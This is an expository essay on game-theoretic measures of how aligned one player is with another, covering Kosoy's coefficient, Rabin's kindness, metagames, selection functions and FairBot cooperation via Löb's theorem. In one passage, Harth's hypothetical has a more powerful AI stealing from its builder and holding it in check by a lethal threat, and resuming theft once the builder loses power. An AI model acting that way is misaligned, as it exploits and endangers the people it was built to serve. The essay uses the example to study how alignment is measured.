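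In some games, the players cannot both score 1. Colman and colleagues take an example from Allan Gibbard, in which two housemates each paint their bedroom white or yellow. A wants the rooms to differ, B wants them to match, and both have a weaker preference for white. Here are their rankings, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with A's first.

| | B paints white | B paints yellow |
|---|---|---|
| **A paints white** | 2, 4 | 4, 1 |
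| **A paints yellow** | 3, 2 | 1, 3 |

If both rooms are white, B can help A by switching to yellow, and A can help B by switching to yellow too. B can then help A by going back to white, and A can help B by doing the same. Both rooms are white again, so housemates who keep choosing for each other's benefit never settle on their colours. If we treat the rankings as utilities, the game has a Berge equilibrium in which each housemate chooses white or yellow with equal probability. But then neither housemate's choice affects the other's expected utility, which is 2.5 either way, and both scores are undefined.

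Two scores of 1 also don't guarantee that the players benefit from each other's help. Colman and colleagues went through all 12 symmetric two-action games in which each player ranks the four outcomes without ties. In one of them, whose actions we can call "keep" and "give", the players rank the outcomes as follows.

| | B keeps | B gives |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps** | 3, 3 | 4, 1 |
| **A gives** | 1, 4 | 2, 2 |

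B's giving always helps A. If both give, each scores 1 and gets 2, while if both keep, each scores 0 and gets 3. Each player gives up more than it gets back from the other's gift, so both would prefer that neither gives. People who think cooperation leaves the players better off will not want to call mutual giving cooperative. The coefficient can't detect this problem because A's payoffs alone don't show what B gave up.

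Konstantin Vaisman proposed an extra condition that deals with this case. A Berge equilibrium must also give each player at least as much as that player could guarantee itself alone. Either player can guarantee itself 3 by keeping, so mutual giving fails the condition. Mutual cooperation in the running game passes, since it gives each player 3 and neither can guarantee itself more than 1. But an observer needs u_B to check the condition for B. The condition also doesn't stop a selfish player from gaining by deviating alone, although Colman and colleagues write that it does. In the running game, a selfish player who deviates from mutual cooperation gets 5 instead of 3.

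Two players can also both score 1 and miss an outcome that is better for both. In the Hi-Lo game, both players get 2 if they both choose "high", 1 if they both choose "low", and nothing if they choose differently. If A chooses "low", the best B can do for A is to choose "low" too. Both players then have a coefficient of 1 but get half the payoff they could have had, because the coefficient takes the other player's strategy as given. As Colman and colleagues note, Berge equilibrium gives players no reason to prefer "high" to "low".

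Economists call an outcome that meets the two-player version of Berge's condition "mutual-max". Rabin (1992), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, uses the term for outcomes where each person maximises the other's material payoff, and "mutual-min" for those where each minimises it. When both coefficients are defined, mutual-max outcomes are those where both players score 1, and mutual-min outcomes are those where both score 0. In his theory, people like to help those who help them and to hurt those who hurt them. The outcomes in which people act on those feelings are roughly the mutual-max and mutual-min ones when the material stakes are small, and roughly the Nash equilibria when the stakes are large. In the running game, mutual cooperation is mutual-max and mutual defection is mutual-min, so the theory allows for both when the stakes are small.

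### What else could B have done?

The coefficient depends on B's other options, including ones that B would never use. Suppose B has a third action in the Prisoner's Dilemma that leaves A with −97. If A cooperates, B can now give A anything between −97 and 3, a range of 100. When B exploits A by defecting, A gets 0 and B scores (0 + 97)/100 = 0.97. Without the third action, B would score 0 for the same choice, even though A's result is the same.

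Generous options distort the score in the other direction. If B's third action instead gives A 100 but is ruinous for B, ordinary cooperation with a cooperating A scores only 3/100 = 0.03.

The score of 0.97 is high because B had a terrible option and didn't take it. Hardly anyone would call a mugger considerate for leaving the victim alive, though one could defend the score as a measure of where B's choice falls among B's options. Almost everybody has some terrible option almost all the time, so if an observer lists every physically possible action, nearly all conduct will score close to 1. If the observer leaves out the actions that B would never consider, the score depends on a judgement about B, usually about what B wants.

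Rabin needed a measure of kindness for his theory, and it turns out to be closely related to Kosoy's. He also keeps A's strategy fixed and divides by the range of what B could give A. But he measures from an equitable payoff instead of from the worst one:

kindness = (u_A(α, β) − equitable payoff) / (max u_A(α, β′) − min u_A(α, β′)).

The equitable payoff is halfway between the highest and lowest payoffs that B could give A, ignoring any option for which another of B's options would be a Pareto improvement. Kindness is therefore the Kosoy coefficient minus the score that B would get for giving A the equitable payoff. It is positive when B is kind and negative when unkind. If A cooperates in the running game, B can give A 3 or 0, so the equitable payoff is 1.5. B's kindness is then 0.5 for cooperating and −0.5 for defecting.

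If B also has the action that leaves A with −97, and that action is bad for B too, it is Pareto-dominated, so the equitable payoff stays at 1.5 and exploiting A still counts as unkind. The kindness value shrinks to −0.015 because the −97 action still widens the range of A's possible payoffs, but the sign is right. If the −97 action would instead give B 6, it isn't dominated. The equitable payoff then falls to −47, and exploiting A has a kindness of 0.47. That result is also defensible, since B gave up something to spare A. But an observer can only tell the two cases apart by knowing whether B would have gained from the −97 action, which requires some knowledge of u_B.

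### Bringing B's utility back

Kosoy noted that the coefficient can depend on u_B if we use u_B to restrict which strategies count. For example, we can assume that B plays a best response to A. The coefficient then measures how much B helps or harms A by pursuing its own interests.

With that assumption, B's best response gets the scores Turner wanted in his two extreme cases. In a zero-sum game, it scores 0 because whatever maximises u_B minimises u_A. In a common-payoff game, it scores 1 because whatever maximises u_B also maximises u_A. Both results hold whenever B's choice affects A's utility, and rescaling either player's utilities doesn't change them.

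The coefficient gives less satisfactory results between the extremes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, B's best response is to defect, which scores 0, the same as in a zero-sum game. Yet both players would gain by moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. The coefficient misses this gain because it holds A's strategy fixed, and the gain appears only when both players change their strategies.

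When B has two actions and strictly prefers one of them, B's best response can only score 0 or 1, or have an undefined score. If we assume that B plays a best response, Kosoy's coefficient therefore never places the small games Turner asked about between the two ends of his scale.

The Stag Hunt shows another problem. If A hunts stag with a probability above 3/4, B's best response is to hunt stag, which scores 1. If the probability is lower but still above zero, B's best response is to hunt hare, which scores 0. A player who merely fears having to hunt the stag alone therefore gets the same score as one who exploits a cooperator.

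Another way to bring in u_B is to assume that the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium. B's score in the Stag Hunt then depends on which of the three equilibria the players reach: it is 1 if both hunt stag, 3/4 if each hunts stag with probability 3/4, and undefined if both hunt hare. An observer who knows both utility functions therefore still has to find out which equilibrium the players have reached.

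In Matching Pennies, the coefficient is undefined at the only equilibrium. B is willing to randomise only if A chooses heads and tails with equal probability, which makes B's two actions equally good for B. Because the game is zero-sum, they are then equally good for A too, so B has no influence over A's expected utility and the coefficient is 0/0. The same thing happens in every zero-sum game with an equilibrium in which B randomises over all its actions. Kosoy called the coefficient "systematically" ill-defined in such cases. The problem doesn't arise in the Stag Hunt because the players' interests are neither identical nor opposed. When A hunts stag with probability 3/4, B expects 3 either way, but A expects 3.75 if B hunts stag and only 0.75 if B hunts hare.

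Kosoy's remedy is to let B move after seeing what A has done. A strategy for B is then a plan such as "show whatever A shows". In Matching Pennies, B can plan always to match or always to mismatch, so B can give A anything from −1 to 1, even if A tossed a coin to choose its side. A selfish B always mismatches and scores 0, as we would expect in a game of pure conflict. The remedy works only if B sees the actual penny. If B learns only that A is equally likely to show either side, B has no more influence over A's payoff than before.

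Letting B move second also changes the game. In the Stag Hunt, a player A who expects B to respond selfishly can now hunt stag without the fear that made the original game difficult, because B will see A's choice and join in. B then scores 1, but this score describes how B would behave in a safer situation than the one the players were in.

Rohin Shah, another AI researcher in the discussion, thought the coefficient's main strength was that it didn't need u_B, and he liked it much less when u_B restricted the strategies. The examples support his view. Without u_B, the coefficient is a clear measure of what B did for A, but adding u_B turns it into a rough measure of incentives that can't be used to judge a B whose preferences nobody knows.

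### Can an outcome be aligned?

Turner accepted Kosoy's answer as solving his problem, or at least an important version of it. He described it as measuring B's impact on A compared with the best and worst impact B could have had. One reader objected that it answered a different question, because alignment is a property of agents and incentives, while outcomes are only favourable or unfavourable. When people ask whether an AI system is aligned with them, they want to know whether it will tend to act in their interests across many situations, and a score for one choice in one game can't show that.

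The reader considered answering the objection by treating everything B ever does as a single game, with B's whole program as its strategy. A high coefficient would then mean that B's behaviour over its whole existence was good for A. But the reader thought this would add nothing to the simpler request that B's behaviour should have high expected utility for A.

The coefficient does add something, because it takes account of what B was able to do. Suppose A's utility starts at 0. One helper can raise it to 1 and does so, while another can raise it to 100 but raises it only to 10. A is better off with the second helper, who scores 0.1, but the first, who scores 1, has done everything possible for A. Someone choosing whom to make more powerful would want to know this. The reader's main point still stands, though. Calculating the coefficient for a whole program requires knowing what the program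 would do in situations that haven't come up. That is a fact about how B responds, and we can't learn it from one observed choice.

Rafael Harth, who also took part in the discussion, proposed measuring incentives instead. The measure ranks B's actions twice, first by how good they are for A and then by how good they are for B. Both rankings assume that A moves second and responds in its own interest. B's alignment with A is the similarity between the two rankings, from −1 if they are opposite to 1 if they are the same.

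In the Prisoner's Dilemma, A always responds by defecting. B's cooperation gives A 5 instead of 1, while B's defection gives B 1 instead of 0. Ranking B's actions by A's payoff therefore gives the opposite order to ranking them by B's own, so B scores −1 on Harth's measure. In the Stag Hunt, A responds to stag with stag and to hare with hare. Hunting stag is then better for both players, so B scores 1, and the measure doesn't count caution as hostility.

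It can also rate the two players differently. In Harth's example, A picks a number x and B picks a number y, each either 1 or 2. A's utility is x + y and B's is y − x. B maximizes both players' utilities by picking 2, so B is perfectly aligned with A. A also maximizes its own utility by picking 2, but this minimizes B's, so A scores −1 towards B.

The measure uses only rankings, so it needs no exchange rate, but it does need both players' utility functions. It also has trouble with Matching Pennies. If A moves second, A always matches, so both of B's actions give A 1 and B −1. B's actions therefore tie under each player's utility. Taken literally, the two rankings are the same, which would suggest perfect alignment in a game of pure conflict.

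### Does it matter why B helps?

A player can help another for its own gain. In the Stag Hunt, B has the same Kosoy coefficient whether it hunts stag for A's sake or only to get a payoff of 4.

Harth argued that helping for strategic reasons isn't alignment, using the example of someone who builds an AI more powerful than themselves. Each could steal from the other. If the AI steals, it gains 2 and the builder loses 10. If the builder steals, the AI kills the builder, who loses 100. So the AI steals and the builder doesn't. Now suppose the builder becomes as powerful as the AI, and could also gain 2 by stealing while the AI loses 10. This makes the game a Prisoner's Dilemma. If both players' reasoning leads them to cooperate with opponents who reason as they do, neither will steal.

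The AI's Kosoy coefficient towards its builder rises from 0 to 1, even though the AI wants the same things as before and only the builder's power has changed. Harth's measure gives the AI −1 in both cases, which is why he based it on B's selfish ranking of its actions rather than on what B would decide to do.

Both verdicts are useful, for different purposes. The builder is no longer being robbed, and the coefficient correctly reflects that improvement. But if the builder later loses that power, the AI will have reason to steal again, and the coefficient does not reflect that risk. To predict what B will do when circumstances change, an observer needs to know why B helped, and u_A contains no information about that.

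Vitor proposed measuring B's motive by how much utility B would sacrifice. A player at the bottom of his scale helps others but never gives up any of its own utility to do so. A player in the middle gives up its own utility whenever doing so raises the total, and a player at the top cares only about the other's utility. Formally, he rates B by the changes of strategy that B has not made and that would give A at least a certain amount of utility for each unit B gives up. Vitor later noted that he had got the signs wrong. As written, the definition gives a player who has already done everything possible for the other a score of 0, which was meant for players who sacrifice nothing.

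One way to repair the idea is to ask how much weight B must give A's utility, relative to its own, before B would help. If A cooperates in the running game, B gives up 2 by cooperating and A gains 3, so B will cooperate only if it gives A's utility a weight of at least 2/3. If A defects, B gives up 1 and A gains 4, so a weight of 1/4 is enough. If B's weight is 1/2, it would therefore exploit a cooperator and cooperate with a defector. This behavior is strange, but it follows from caring about A, because A gains more from B's help when A defects.

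Unlike Kosoy's coefficient, this measure distinguishes help that lowers B's own utility from help that B would have given anyway. But it compares units of A's utility with units of B's. If we double B's payoffs, the two thresholds rise to 4/3 and 1/2, although B's preferences between outcomes haven't changed. So the measure again depends on both u_B and the exchange rate.

Some people think intention is part of cooperation. The essay *Defining and Starting to Scale Cooperation* sets two requirements. Both sides must be able either to benefit each other or to defect for a short-term gain, and both must actively decide to reciprocate. Gut bacteria could harm their host by multiplying out of control, but they don't decide not to, so the essay doesn't count their restraint as cooperation. It also doesn't count a child tidying a room for a reward if the parent is unwilling to defect in return.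 Kosoy's coefficient could give both the bacteria and the child a score of 1, since they benefit someone else.

Unlike Harth, the essay allows cooperation for one's own benefit. It discusses the television show *Golden Balls*, in which the last two contestants each choose to split or steal the prize money. If only one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. A contestant who splits has a coefficient of 1, measured in money, whatever the other contestant does. About half of the contestants split. They may be generous, or they may not want the audience to see them steal, but their coefficient is the same either way.

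Experimenters can separate such motives by changing the situation. Colman and colleagues describe an experiment by Batson and Ahmad (2001) in which participants moved second in a single Prisoner's Dilemma and knew that the other player had already defected. Cooperating could no longer influence the other player or return a favour. Nobody in the control group cooperated, but 45% did in a group that the experimenters had led to feel empathy for the other player, who had supposedly just been through a painful break-up. Each cooperator scores 1 and each defector scores 0. The experimenters could attribute the difference to empathy because they had varied it between the groups. An observer who saw one participant cooperate and knew only the other player's payoffs could not have reached that conclusion.

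## Can a player be judged by how it responds to others?

One observed choice reveals little about a player, because it doesn't show what the player would have done if the others had acted differently. A response function specifies what a player does for each thing the others might do. The best-response function is one example, and working it out for B requires u_B. But an observer can also write down B's response function by listing what B does in each case, without knowing why.

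Turner used this idea in the discussion of his question. Suppose A and B are both set to hunt stag, and B may reconsider. One possible B stays with stag. Another switches to hare, which lowers B's own payoff from 4 to 3 and A's from 4 to 0, the lowest B can inflict. Turner thought that the B who stays with stag seems less unaligned with A.

The Kosoy coefficient already separates these partners, since the one who stays scores 1 and the one who switches scores 0. The response function rules out caution as an innocent explanation for the 0. A hunter who doesn't know A's choice may hunt hare in case A does too, but one who answers A's stag with hare can't have that worry. But we still need u_B to call the switch spiteful. If hare were worth 5 to B instead of 3, the same response would be ordinary self-interest, and A's payoffs would be the same.

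### Four ways to respond

In the running game, B has four pure response functions: it can always cooperate, always defect, copy A's action or do the opposite.

| B's response function | A's payoff if A cooperates | A's payoff if A defects | B's coefficient if A cooperates | B's coefficient if A defects | Average coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always defect | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
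| Copy | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Do the opposite | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

Copying A and doing the opposite both average 1/2, even though a copier cooperates only with cooperators and a player who does the opposite cooperates only with defectors. The average measures how often B helps A, so it misses reciprocity, which depends entirely on whether B helps when A cooperates or when A defects.

Averaging A's payoffs before calculating the coefficient gives a slightly worse result. If A is equally likely to take either action, A's expected payoff is 2 against a copier and 2.5 against a player who does the opposite. The scale runs from 0.5, if B always defects, to 4, if B always cooperates. The copier scores 1.5/3.5, or about 0.43, and the player who does the opposite scores about 0.57. Doing the opposite scores higher because B's cooperation is worth 4 to A when A defects and only 3 when A cooperates.

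### Why reciprocity needs more than A's utility

No formula that uses only u_A and B's response function can pick out the copier, because an observer doesn't learn enough from those two things to identify it.

A's payoffs show that B's cooperation is good for A, whatever A does. Together with B's response function, they also show which of A's actions B rewards. If B copies A, it rewards A for cooperating (A gets 3 instead of 1), and if B does the opposite, it rewards A for defecting (5 instead of 0). But reciprocity means returning good for good, so the observer must also know which of A's actions is good for B, and A's payoffs don't show that.

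In the running game, B gets 3 or 5 when A cooperates and 0 or 1 when A defects. If we swap these payoffs and leave A's unchanged, A helps B by defecting. A copier then helps A after A has hurt it and hurts A after A has helped it, while a player who does the opposite of what A did returns good for good and harm for harm. The two response functions have exchanged roles, although neither they nor u_A has changed. A formula that uses only the response function and u_A must give the same verdict in both games, so it must be wrong in one of them.

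The observer can fill the gap by knowing only which of A's actions B prefers, without knowing all of u_B. This requires no exchange rate between the players' utilities. As an illustration, not a definition from the literature, we could call B reciprocal if B's coefficient towards A is higher when A's coefficient towards B is higher. The copier meets this condition in the running game, and the player who does the opposite meets it after the swap. But calculating A's coefficient requires u_B.

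An observer can use a label in place of u_B. If somebody has marked one of A's actions "cooperate", the observer can call B reciprocal when B helps A after that action. Even copying depends on labels, since B can copy A only if their actions share names. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses David Hume's example of two farmers whose corn ripens on successive days and who could help each other harvest it. According to the entry, the first player's cooperation in sequential games like this looks generous or calculating, while the second player's looks fair. Somebody has to decide that these count as the same action before both can be labeled "cooperate".

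In a symmetric game, the action of A's that helps B mirrors the action of B's that helps A. An observer who knows the game is symmetric could use this to identify A's helpful action, but that observer already knows something about u_B.

### Worst cases and weights

An observer who can't predict A might score B by its worst case instead of its average, for example by using the lowest coefficient B gets against any of A's actions. A player who always cooperates would then score 1, and the other three response functions would score 0. This gives a copier the same score as a player who always defects, although A can get 3 from the copier and at most 1 from the defector.

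Looking at A's lowest payoff instead of B's lowest coefficient does put the copier ahead of the player who does the opposite, by 1 to 0. But the copier leads because it never exploits A, which isn't the same as returning good for good. If we swapped B's payoffs, the copier would keep its lead even though it would no longer be reciprocating.

Averages have a different problem, because they need weights on A's actions. If A cooperates with probability q, the copier's average coefficient is q and that of the player who does the opposite is 1 − q, so which of them looks better depends on the weights. Even equal weights aren't neutral, because they depend on how the observer lists A's actions. If we split A's defection into two versions with identical payoffs, A has three actions. With equal weights, the copier's average then falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and that of the player who does the opposite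 rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

If we took the weights from how often A has cooperated in the past, a player's score could change even though its response function hadn't. If A became less cooperative, the score of a player who copies A would fall, and the score of a player who does the opposite would rise.

Another option is to assume that A knows B's response function and maximises u_A. A then cooperates with a copier and defects against everybody else. The copier scores 1, and so does the player who does the opposite, because it answers A's defection with cooperation. The copier's payoff is 3 and the other player's is 0, but the coefficient leaves out B's payoffs.

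### Howard's metagames

In his 1971 book *Paradoxes of Rationality*, Nigel Howard studied questions like whether a self-interested B would choose to be a copier. He had to avoid a problem that arises when each player's action depends on the other's. If A copies B while B does the opposite of A, no pair of actions satisfies both rules. If both copy, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy the rules, and nothing determines which occurs.

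Howard solved this by building the rules in levels. At the first level, B chooses a response function, which sets B's action for each of A's actions. At the next, A chooses a rule that sets A's action for each of B's response functions. He called the resulting games metagames. Here is the first metagame for the running game, with A's payoff listed first.

| | B always cooperates | B always defects | B copies | B does the opposite |
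|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |

If A cooperates and B copies, both get 3. But this isn't an equilibrium, because B could get 5 by switching to always defecting. The only equilibrium is for A to defect and B to always defect.

At the next level, A's rule chooses whether to cooperate or defect against each of B's four response functions, so A has 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. One of them is to cooperate if B is a copier and defect otherwise. Against this rule, B gets 3 by copying, 1 by always defecting, and 0 from either of its other response functions, so copying is B's best choice. A can't improve on its rule either, because A gets 3 by cooperating with a copier and 1 by defecting against one. Both players therefore cooperate in equilibrium.

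Taylor's *The Possibility of Cooperation* lists all 16 rules and marks two more equilibria. In one, A also cooperates with a B who always cooperates, and B copies. In the other, both players always defect. On Howard's theory, the players wouldn't expect mutual defection, because both prefer the alternatives. A would also exploit a B who always cooperates, since this yields 5 instead of 3 and doesn't lower A's payoff against the other response functions. Howard showed that adding more levels produces no new outcomes. Anatol Rapoport, a prominent writer on the Prisoner's Dilemma, declared the paradox resolved.

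Taylor disagreed, because the players in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma choose independently. However much they reason about rules, each must finally cooperate or defect. A's action can depend on B's response function only if A acts later or a referee enforces the connection. If the players could enforce agreements, they could agree to cooperate and would not need metagames. Taylor also pointed out that the solution requires one player's rule to be a level above the other's, but nothing in a symmetric game determines whose. If Howard meant to describe bargaining, a one-shot game is a poor model because it leaves out bluffs, promises and changes of expectation.

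The Stanford entry also raises the question of why A, even after seeing that B intends to copy, should expect B to follow through when B would gain by not doing so. Howard (1976), in *Prisoner's Dilemma: The Solution by General Metagames*, called his solution descriptive, not normative. That may answer people who took the solution as advice, but it doesn't answer Taylor's complaint that the solution describes a different game.

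These objections are much weaker if the rule is a fixed feature of the player. The philosopher Peter Danielson treated a conditional strategy as an algorithm that defines a kind of player, not as an intention the player forms and may abandon. A computer program that reads its opponent before acting could be such a player.

The rule "cooperate only with copiers" doesn't refer to utility, but whether it leads to cooperation depends on both players' utility functions. If we swap B's payoffs as before, B gets 0 by copying against this rule and 5 by always defecting, so the rule rewards B for defecting.

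A player can also reciprocate and still take most of the gains. *My take on higher-order game theory* (Nisan, 2021) describes a player who commits to cooperating with a probability equal to 51% of the other player's. Suppose B does this in the running game and A cooperates with probability p. A's expected payoff is 1 + 1.04p − 0.51p², which increases all the way to p = 1. A therefore cooperates with certainty and expects 1.53, a little more than the 1 it would get from mutual defection. B cooperates 51% of the time and expects 3.98. B cooperates more when A does, but A gets only slightly more than half of what it would get from a copier.

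*Confusions re: Higher-Level Game Theory* (Diffractor, 2021) builds a similar hierarchy and finds the same asymmetry. If one player is a level above the other, their rules settle on a pair of actions, but two players on the same level may cycle without settling. Diffractor also argues that a utility function shouldn't be part of the basic description of an agent, because the agent is just its strategy. For example, the sun rises whatever anybody does, so giving it a utility function would change nothing.

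### Describing players by how they choose

A branch of mathematics called higher-order game theory also leaves utility functions out of its basic description of a player. *Higher-Order Game Theory* (Hedges, Oliva and colleagues, 2015) describes a player by a selection function, which takes in what each of the player's options would lead to and returns the options the player regards as good. The theory is "higher-order" because the input to a selection function is itself a function, from options to outcomes. Nisan uses the same name for a different subject, the study of agents who reason about each other's reasoning.

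If A cooperates in the running game, B's input maps cooperating to mutual cooperation and defecting to B exploiting A. A utility maximiser's selection function returns the option whose outcome has the highest u_B. Other selection functions don't maximise anything. Cleo Nardo, who wrote about the theory in 2023 with AI safety in mind, gives the example of a satisficer, who accepts any option at least as good as some default option. A player who always defects has a selection function that ignores its input.

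B's response function in a particular game follows from its selection function. For each of A's actions, we work out what each of B's options would lead to and which options B would accept. But the selection function also covers other games. Hedges and colleagues separate the rules of a game from the players, so we can put the same player in different situations. This partly answers the objection that alignment belongs to an agent across many situations rather than to one outcome.

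Nash equilibrium carries over to these players. Let q(a, b) be the outcome when A does a and B does b, and let ε_A and ε_B be the players' selection functions. The actions a and b are in equilibrium if

a ∈ ε_A(a′ ↦ q(a′, b)) and b ∈ ε_B(b′ ↦ q(a, b′)).

The function a′ ↦ q(a′, b) gives the outcome of each of A's options if B keeps to b. The condition means that each player's selection function accepts that player's action, given what the other does. For utility maximisers, this is Nash equilibrium in pure strategies, as *Compositional game theory* (2016) notes. *A generalisation of Nash's theorem with higher-order functionals* (Hedges, 2013) extends Nash's proof that finite games have a mixed-strategy equilibrium to games defined by selection functions.

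In one example from Hedges and colleagues, three judges vote for one of two contestants, here called Red and Blue, and the majority wins. The first judge wants Red to win. The other two only want to have voted for the winner, so their selection function returns any vote that matches the result it leads to. The game has four equilibria, the outcomes where the second and third judges vote the same way. The first judge then can't change the result, so either vote is acceptable. If the second and third judges disagreed, the first would make Red win, and whichever judge had voted for Blue would want to switch.

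A payoff table can represent this game too, as Hedges and colleagues acknowledge, but somebody has to check who was in the majority for every combination of votes. One reader of Nardo's work objected that most of the behaviours the theory allows would also maximise some utility function. The objection seems right for small examples like the judges. The theory mainly lets us describe players more directly, without inventing utilities for them.

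### What would cooperation mean for such players?

Suppose that in the running game A maximises u_A, while B's selection function returns whichever action matches A's. Mutual defection is then the only equilibrium. The equilibrium condition holds B's action fixed when evaluating A's choice, so A defects, and B matches it. A would cooperate only if it expected B's action to change along with its own.

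Nardo speculatively suggests building such expectations into the equilibrium condition. If A and B are exact replicas, each could assume that the other will choose the same action. Each would then expect to get 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so two utility maximisers would cooperate. The same selection functions can therefore lead to cooperation or defection, depending on what each player assumes about the other's action.

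Higher-order game theory removes u_B from the description of B, but we still need a standard for what is good for A. The equilibrium condition can't provide one. When both players defect, A's selection function accepts A's action because defecting is the best A can do against a defector. That doesn't mean B has treated A well, since A gets 1 and would have got 5 if B had cooperated.

We can use A's selection function as a standard if we know what A would choose outside the game. We could offer A a choice between the outcomes of mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and then between other pairs. If A chooses consistently, we can infer how it ranks the outcomes. For example, we could then say that B cooperates when it takes the action A would have chosen for it. If A maximises utility, this happens exactly when B's coefficient is 1 or undefined.

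But this definition uses A's preferences again, and it fails if A doesn't have any. If A always defects regardless of the outcomes, its choices don't show a ranking of them. There is a related problem with the two judges who only want to have voted for the winner. We can't say which contestant they would like someone else to vote for until we know how they voted.

Hedges and colleagues also describe a couple who want to spend the evening together, although she prefers ballet and he prefers football. Her selection function returns options that put them at the ballet together, if there are any, and otherwise any option that puts them together. If he is at the football match, she goes there too. Her rule contains no utilities and no exchange rate between his and hers, but it looks cooperative only because he wants her company. If he had wanted an evening alone, she would follow the same rule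 and spoil it.

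## How can programs that read each other cooperate without mentioning utilities?

A rule like "cooperate only with copiers" works only if a player can find out the other player's rule before acting. People can rarely do this, but a computer program can read another program's source code. Suppose A and B each write a program to play the Prisoner's Dilemma for them. Each program receives the other's code and outputs "cooperate" or "defect", and the two outputs determine the payoffs.

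Tennenholtz, in *Program Equilibrium* (2004), treats the choice of program as a game of its own. Let u_A(P, Q) and u_B(P, Q) be the players' expected utilities when A submits program P and B submits program Q. The pair (P, Q) is a program equilibrium if

u_A(P, Q) ≥ u_A(P′, Q) and u_B(P, Q) ≥ u_B(P, Q′)

for all other programs P′ and Q′. In other words, it is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the players choose programs.

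Every program must produce an output, whichever program it meets. Tennenholtz ensures this by using a simple programming language without loops. He saw program equilibrium as a way to define exactly what "I will cooperate if you will cooperate" means, the kind of conditional move that Nigel Howard and Danielson had discussed. Unlike in Howard's metagames, neither player's rule has to be a level above the other's.

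### Cooperating only with exact copies

The simplest program that sustains cooperation checks whether the other program's text is identical to its own. It cooperates if the texts match and defects otherwise. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls this program CliqueBot.

If both players submit CliqueBot, the texts match and each player gets 3. If B submits anything else, A's CliqueBot defects, and B gets at most 1. The same is true for A, so neither player can gain by switching and the pair is a program equilibrium. Tennenholtz points out that this uses von Neumann's idea that a program is both a list of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

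CliqueBot's condition contains no utilities. If we double B's payoffs, the program does the same thing, and the pair is still an equilibrium because B would get at most 2 instead of 6 by switching programs.

Others had found this program before Tennenholtz. In the 1980s, the economist Ken Binmore imagined idealised computers that exchange descriptions of themselves before playing, but he thought that cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma was irrational. J. V. Howard (not the Nigel Howard of the metagames) and Preston McAfee each described a program equivalent to CliqueBot. Caspar Oesterheld, who has worked on program equilibrium, told Filan in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* that people reinvented the setting about three times.

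CliqueBot defects against programs that differ from it in ways that don't matter, such as having an extra space or saying "if the texts differ, defect, otherwise cooperate" instead of "if the texts are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect". Two people who both want to cooperate and both think of CliqueBot will get 1 each unless they agree on the exact text beforehand. As Barasz and colleagues note, a population of such programs would split into cliques that defect against each other.

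A programmer could give CliqueBot a list of other texts to accept. But the programmer would have to work out in advance which programs deserve cooperation, and CliqueBot still couldn't judge a program that isn't on the list.

Looser checks of a program's text are easy to fool. Filan took part in a tournament for programs that could read each other, and many entrants wrote programs that cooperated with any program containing a particular string. Oesterheld recalls an earlier tournament with similar entries, where he thinks the winner included the right words and defected anyway.

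### FairBot

A better program would look at what the other program does instead of how it is written. Barasz and colleagues study a program called FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if there is a proof and defects otherwise.

The proofs are in Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Logicians can encode programs as numbers, which turns a claim about a program's output into a claim about numbers. For now, we assume that FairBot can search through all proofs, however long.

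FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, because there is a short proof that it cooperates, and defects against a program that always defects. No program can exploit FairBot as long as Peano Arithmetic proves only true statements, because FairBot cooperates only after finding a proof that the other program cooperates too.

The outcome is much harder to predict when FairBot meets another FairBot. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does. Mutual cooperation would be consistent with this rule, but so would mutual defection, where neither program finds a proof because the other hasn't found one. Critch (2016) reports in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that he asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen in a version of this case, and that all of them got it wrong at first. Most expected both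 programs to find no proof and defect.

In fact both cooperate, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed. The proof uses a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

### Löb's theorem

Let ⊢ p mean that Peano Arithmetic proves the statement p. Let □p be the statement, written in the language of arithmetic, that p has a proof. Löb's theorem is

if ⊢ □p → p, then ⊢ p.

In words, if the system can prove "if p has a proof, then p is true", then it can prove p itself.

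This is surprising because "if p has a proof, then p is true" seems safe to assume about any statement. Critch uses the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture, to show why the system can't assume this. Suppose the hypothesis is false, but the system can prove that if the hypothesis has a proof, it is true. By Löb's theorem, the system could then prove the hypothesis, even though it is false. A system that proves only true statements therefore can't prove that its own proofs are reliable in every case.

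To prove the theorem, we start from a statement s that is equivalent to "if s has a proof, then p", or s ↔ (□s → p). A standard result in logic guarantees that s exists. We assume that the system proves □p → p. The argument then has five steps, all of which the system can carry out.

1. Suppose s has a proof. Then □s → p has a proof as well, because it is equivalent to s.
2. The system can check the proof of s, so □s has a proof too.
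3. Putting these two proofs together gives a proof of p. So if s has a proof, p has a proof, and by our assumption p is true. This establishes □s → p.
4. But □s → p is equivalent to s, so we have just proved s.
5. Since s has a proof, □s is true, and p follows from step 3.

### Why two FairBots cooperate

Suppose A and B both submit a FairBot. Let X be the statement that A's program cooperates, and Y the statement that B's program cooperates. The two texts don't have to be the same. We need only the rule that each program follows, which Peano Arithmetic can read off from its code:

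□X → Y and □Y → X.

If X and Y both have proofs, then both programs cooperate:

(□X ∧ □Y) → (X ∧ Y).

A proof of "X and Y" contains a proof of each part:

□(X ∧ Y) → (□X ∧ □Y).

Together, these two lines give

□(X ∧ Y) → (X ∧ Y).

This is the condition in Löb's theorem, with "X and Y" in place of p. So Peano Arithmetic proves "X and Y", both programs find the proofs they are looking for, and both cooperate.

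The argument doesn't work for mutual defection because FairBot searches just for a proof of cooperation and defects only if it finds none.

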